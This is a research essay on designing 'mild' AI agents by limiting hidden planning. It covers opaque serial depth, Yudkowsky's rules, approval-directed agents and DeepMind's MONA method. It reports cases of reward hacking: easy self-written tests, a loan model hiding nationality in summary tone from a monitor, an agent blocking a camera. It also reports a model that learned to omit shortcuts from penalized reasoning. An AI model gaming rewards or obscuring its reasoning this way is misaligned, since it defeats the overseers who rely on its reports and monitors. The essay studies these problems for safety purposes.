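With ten options per step, seven hidden steps are enough to pick out a plan rarer than one in a million. But bits of selection don't measure how many plans the model examined, because it may have memorized the route.

Models that had learned a five-step strategy could also carry it out over as many as eight steps, so the limit on discovery isn't a limit on execution. Xu infers that longer hidden strategies may have to be taught explicitly or written out. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so the present ceiling may be higher.

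Models also seem to plan only a short way ahead internally when they do write out their reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict what a model would write next from its internal activity. The top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time, but only for the next two steps. Predictions reached further ahead on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. On other tasks, the study found no sign that the model had a precise plan for the whole argument near the beginning.

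An engineer can also use a network's design to calculate an upper limit on how much step-by-step computation it can do internally. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written word. Each step in that computation depends on the one before, so adding processors can't shorten it. They calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for other networks.

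If written reasoning counts as interpretable, this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard language model, because longer computations have to pass through the text. The Sokoban network has no such constraint, because it carries its hidden activity from one move to the next. Six extra thinking steps give it 54 more layers of computation with no written output in between.

Opaque serial depth is useful for designing mild agents because developers can set it before training and outsiders can ask about it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a more specific version of the measure and argues that companies should disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who responded to concerns about the company's Astra model by saying that the depth of its current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.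 If so, the longest hidden chains of reasoning have not grown much since GPT-4.

Depth limits the length of a hidden search but does little to limit its width, because a network can consider many alternatives at once in the same layer. The Sokoban network does this when it extends several routes together. *MUX* (2026) describes language models trained to search this way in latent tokens, which are internal states that the model passes to itself in place of words. In one task, the model must find the smallest total, zero or above, that it can make by adding or subtracting each number in a list. For 2, 5 and 9 the answer is 2, because 9 − 5 − 2 = 2. Ten numbers have 1,024 possible combinations of signs, but the model needs only ten latent tokens, one for each number. Of the methods compared, this one gave the best results on this task and on a similar card game.

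A model searching in written reasoning has to consider alternatives mostly one at a time, but it can continue for thousands of tokens. It can also return to an earlier idea, use the result of a long calculation, or run a program. For standard language models, the longest searches therefore probably happen in writing, where an engineer can count the tokens and stop the model. Hidden planning still matters because a few steps of it may be enough to determine what the model searches for in its written reasoning.

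Models that reason in latent tokens would weaken this advantage. If a model with 100 layers fed its hidden state back to itself 50 times before writing a word, its longest hidden chain would be about 5,000 layers instead of 100. By contrast, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that a model of a different design keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning. It warns that future models might not, particularly after a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only final results.

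## Can the reasoning itself be made mild?

Stopping a model after a fixed number of tokens limits how long it reasons in writing, but even a short search can pursue the wrong goal. Some researchers have therefore proposed ways to control the content of the reasoning. A designer could write rules for every step of thought, or have the agent learn from an overseer which steps are acceptable.

### Rules for every part of the thinking

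Yudkowsky's role-playing story has the most detailed set of design rules. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that the story's characters have plans for a limited AI, which they would build only in an emergency and with every safeguard they have thought of. Even then they don't expect it to be safe, and they compare it to a bomb, whose builder shouldn't be surprised if it explodes.

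Several of the rules apply to every subtask of the system's thinking as well as to the whole task. The system must not run a loop that repeats until it succeeds. It lists ten members of a category instead of all of them, and it stops looking for a strategy once it finds one or five minutes have passed. It accepts the first adequate solution. It prefers solutions that are unsurprising given what it expects, but not the least surprising one, because that would also be an extreme. It also thinks about separate subjects separately.

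Yudkowsky bans the search for best solutions because a hard search ends at a solution where one quality is at its maximum and other qualities that go with it are extreme too. Such extremes are more likely to break something. He makes an exception for small formal spaces that the programmers know in advance, which could include the routes on a fixed map or the options on a garage's printed price list.

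Suppose the car-painting planner draws plans from the base distribution one at a time and stops at the first that scores at least 0.95. Three of the five options pass, with a combined base probability of 0.3, and the accepted plan is a factory takeover one time in 300. If the planner may draw only ten plans, it finds no acceptable plan about 3% of the time and has to give up. Adding a rule against any plan with a base probability below 1% excludes the takeover but still allows the second coat, and the planner succeeds about as often as before.

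The same rules apply to buying the paint. The planner considers a few shops and takes the first one with a suitable pink. It checks the finished car once or twice and stops, because its designers have specified that a 99.9% chance of success is as good as 99.99%. Under another rule, the system ignores possibilities less likely than one in a million and raises an alarm if no plan looks adequate without them. That rule alone would not restrain a maximizer here, because the takeover scores 0.0099 higher than the second-coat plan, a difference nearly 10,000 times the one-in-a-million cutoff.

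Surprise is harder to measure than the table suggests. Any detailed plan is extremely improbable word for word, so the system has to judge how surprising each kind of plan is. A takeover might then pass as "securing the paint supply". The system also has to judge the plan as a whole, since a very rare plan can consist entirely of ordinary steps.

### What the rules would cost

The rules would reduce performance only slightly on a job like painting a car, but much more on a job that ordinary plans can't accomplish, because ten drafts would almost never include a good one. Yudkowsky seems to have such jobs in mind, since one of his examples is designing a tool that handles molecules. His rule measures surprise against the system's own expectations, so a brilliant design might count as ordinary for a system with enough knowledge of chemistry. This would restore some of the lost ability. But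 the safety of the design would then depend on a distribution that nobody had tested, as it does when a quantilizer draws from its own planner's proposals.

Another rule is to divide a task into stages and give each stage to a separate copy of the system, which considers nothing beyond the end of its own stage. Each stage then needs a short description of a satisfactory result. Painting a car divides easily into sanding, priming, spraying and drying, but a negotiation with a customer who keeps changing their mind would be much harder to divide.

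Yudkowsky proposes keeping subjects apart in an agent's reasoning because he thinks many of the threats come from reasoning across them. A system designing a molecular tool shouldn't also be thinking about its operators. A painting agent that combined chemistry with knowledge of the inspector's habits might invent a cheap film that looks like paint under the inspector's lamp. But without combining chemistry with knowledge of the neighbourhood, the agent wouldn't notice that its fumes would drift into the school next door. A separate questioner could catch this only if it was allowed to think about both subjects. The rule therefore sacrifices some safety as well as some ability.

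The rules also depend on someone writing the system's thinking as a program, so they only partly fit a trained network. An engineer can limit how many tokens a language model writes, but no engineer wrote the competition between routes in the Sokoban network, so a rule against finding the best route had no code to apply to. A network would have to learn the rules in training.

The story's characters consider a more ambitious system that understands what the rules are for and can supply the ones its designers forgot, but they think it is too difficult to build in a hurry. Christiano's proposal is closer to this idea than to a list of rules.

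### Thoughts that an overseer would approve of

In the Arbital essay that also contains his answer to the regress, Christiano describes an agent with an overseer called Hugh. The agent estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in practice. The agent is still a maximizer, so any mildness has to come from the ratings. If Hugh would give 0.9 to spraying the car and 0 to taking over the factories, the agent sprays the car.

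The agent has to think to predict Hugh's ratings. If it chose its calculations because they improved its predictions, it would have an internal goal, even though it chose its actions by Hugh's approval. Christiano therefore wants the agent to choose calculations the same way, performing one because Hugh would rate the decision to do so highly. For example, Hugh could rate which lines of play a chess program explores as well as its moves.

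Christiano expects that an internally approval-directed agent would not exploit Hugh's mistakes. Suppose Hugh would give 0.99 to a plan that uses a paint with a reassuring name and harmful fumes. An agent that searched all plans for the highest predicted rating would find this plan. An internally approval-directed agent first has to decide whether to run that search. Hugh would rate the thought "look for plans that Hugh overrates" low, so the agent doesn't look. This resembles Turner's argument about the diamond agent, which avoids imagining a skilled deceiver, except that Turner's agent relies on its own values and Christiano's relies on Hugh's predicted opinion.

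The argument is convincing for deliberate exploitation, but an agent can also exploit errors without meaning to. Hugh might see nothing wrong with the thought "draft a million plans and keep the one Hugh would rate highest", yet the winning plan would probably be one he overrates. To object, he would have to know that very wide searches are dangerous, perhaps from a list like Yudkowsky's. Always taking the highest-rated next thought causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because the optimizer's curse applies to thoughts as well as plans. Comparing only a handful of thoughts would reduce the effect.

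The agent's behavior also depends heavily on how Hugh uses the scale. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. Christiano suggests Hugh should judge the decision by what the agent knew, and rate driving onto a bad bridge much lower than being too cautious. Hugh needs to take the same care when rating thoughts. If a safety check finds a fault 1% of the time and Hugh rates each check by whether it turned out to be needed, running the check has an expected rating of 0.01, and the agent will skip it.

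A careless overseer may do limited damage, however. Christiano expects that if Hugh rated actions superficially, the agent would behave sloppily instead of pursuing a distorted version of his values, and that people would soon notice.

### Does this only move the problem inside?

One objection is that someone still has to build the machinery that predicts Hugh's ratings, and the familiar dangers of goals and search could reappear there. Christiano has replied that mistakes in this machinery would matter only if they could cause irreversible trouble while the agent chose a single action, because harmful actions would get low ratings. The best counterexample he could find, which he didn't take very seriously, was that someone might threaten the part of the agent that manages its memory into forgetting a crucial fact.

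His reply is reasonable for an agent that thinks briefly before each small action, but weaker for one that writes thousands of tokens and runs its own programs before answering, if its designers treat all of this as a single action.

Christiano wrote that the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent of this kind without goals arising inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. One difficulty he foresaw is that there is far more data about cause and effect than about what people approve of. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't help, because it gives a model no information about which thoughts people would approve of.

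### An overseer the agent carries with it

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, tries to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without the training methods Christiano proposed for it, which Byrnes doubts would ever produce a very powerful AI. Byrnes identifies two limits. The first is that people can't inspect every plan an AI considers. Even one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and an AI doing important work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The agent therefore needs a learned copy of its overseer, and the second limit is that this copy will be wrong in places. If it made one serious mistake per million evaluations, it would make about 1,000 in a billion.

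The copy also knows only what the overseer knows. If an AI inventing new nanotechnology considered exploring a phenomenon the overseer had never heard of, the copy would not know how to rate that plan. This matters less for a mild agent with an ordinary job, such as painting a car, because Hugh understands what that involves.

Byrnes gives human pride as an example of the mechanism. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick would please Hugh later, but the Hugh that Alex imagines while planning it is appalled, so Alex drops the plan. The imagined Hugh judges plans inside Alex's head, as the learned copy would inside the agent. Byrnes thinks this feeling comes from an innate drive in the brain, and admits that stronger motives can override it.

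The example shows that a generally intelligent mind can work this way at least some of the time. It is weaker evidence about a mind that searches hard. Alex probably considers only a few ways to win Hugh's respect. An agent that considered a million might find one that the imagined Hugh failed to recognize as deception.

A commenter also pointed out that if imagined approval differs from what is really good, no feedback corrects it. Another suggested rewarding the AI for explaining new concepts in terms that the simulated overseer could follow. This might help with unfamiliar technology, though it would also reward explanations that only seemed clear. The first commenter also worried that if designers make an AI safer by limiting its intelligence, someone will copy the design and remove the limit. This worry applies to Yudkowsky's rules too. Byrnes does not claim to know whether the analogy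 leads to a safe design.

### Training on steps instead of outcomes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned a related idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what the agent learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action a in situation s according to

reward for a in s + expected total of all later rewards

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) replaces this with

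reward for a in s + approval of a in s

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see how each step is useful. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in an unwanted way by taking two or more steps that work only in combination.

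In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that was graded on those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, and its programs did badly on better, held-out tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-out ones. Models in both groups tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

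In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the summary made the finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, the model performed about as well as is possible without using nationality.

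The third was a small grid game in which the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can score with both. Each move loses it 0.01 points, so the second box is worth up to 100 extra moves. An agent that optimized far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and one trained with MONA did not.

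### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer's approval not being based on outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and then scoring the result. The tone code reappeared, because it influenced the fixed copy too. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems like a good idea, not whether it worked. Even expert advice can make approval depend on outcomes. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the code and predict a high score, which would raise the approval the model receives without anyone explaining why.

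MONA limits how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning, but not how hard the agent thinks within a step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by misleading the person who rates it. If a step allows thousands of tokens of reasoning, the agent can use them all to look for the most persuasive text. In the programming experiment, the agent could also have cheated in one step by writing a program that listed the expected answers.

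The remedy is to use smaller steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm on its own. A designer could go further and treat each paragraph of written reasoning as a step. Developers could then train a system using Christiano's internal approval, and the overseer could judge each paragraph by Yudkowsky's rules. Nobody seems to have tried this combination, and it would need an enormous number of ratings.

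MONA would also make an agent somewhat less capable. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so MONA would probably never have taught it. For this reason, and because current risks are limited, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems. They also warn that MONA only removes a reason to learn tricks an overseer wouldn't approve, so a model whose character came from other parts of its training might use them anyway.

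*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens in the camera game when a learned overseer gives the approval. The first two rows of the table use results published with the original code, and the third is Heath's best run.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Plays as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
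| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent mostly failed at the game. An agent that can't reliably push one box into a hole won't manage to cheat, which takes two boxes. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. Longer training might teach the agent either to play properly or to cheat. The result does show how much MONA's success depended on an overseer that already knew the right way to play, which is a very small-scale example of the first of Byrnes's limits.

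### Penalizing what a model writes

A simpler approach than MONA would be to penalize a model whenever its written reasoning shows signs of hard search, such as comparing hundreds of plans. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar experiment that Google ran by accident, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

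Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and did not produce any model that Google released. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

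If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement.

The same thing could happen with a penalty on visible search. If searching hard still earns a better final score, a model can get that score and avoid the penalty by searching as before and writing about it less. Its reasoning would look mild, but training would have changed only how it writes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) adds to this concern by reporting that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to.

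A penalty on visible search might still limit the search somewhat. Models can do only a few steps of planning without writing them down, so a model that stopped writing out its search could no longer do its longest searches. But it could also keep writing them in disguise, as the loan model did with nationality. The reward for correct decisions was enough to make that model use a code, even without a penalty. When Farquhar and colleagues reversed the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, it still passed the information on through tone. They suspect that it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

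This suggests that the developer should change what the final score rewards instead of how the reasoning reads. Under MONA, the score for the answer never reinforces the earlier reasoning, so training does not reward the model for hiding a search there to improve its answer. The model could still search silently while writing the answer, since the score does reinforce that step. Light pressure on the written reasoning may also be less harmful. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, reports that adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the reward can produce more capable and better aligned agents when the optimization is light.

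Google's policy is not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer of mild agents has good reason to do the same and rely on limits that don't depend on the content of the reasoning, such as a maximum number of tokens or a ban on starting other programs. The reasoning then remains useful for checking whether the agent is mild. A developer who penalizes the reasoning needs another check, such as puzzles that require a known number of planning steps. If the model writes out two steps but reliably solves new puzzles that need ten, it is doing the rest of its search outside the written reasoning, where the penalty doesn't apply.
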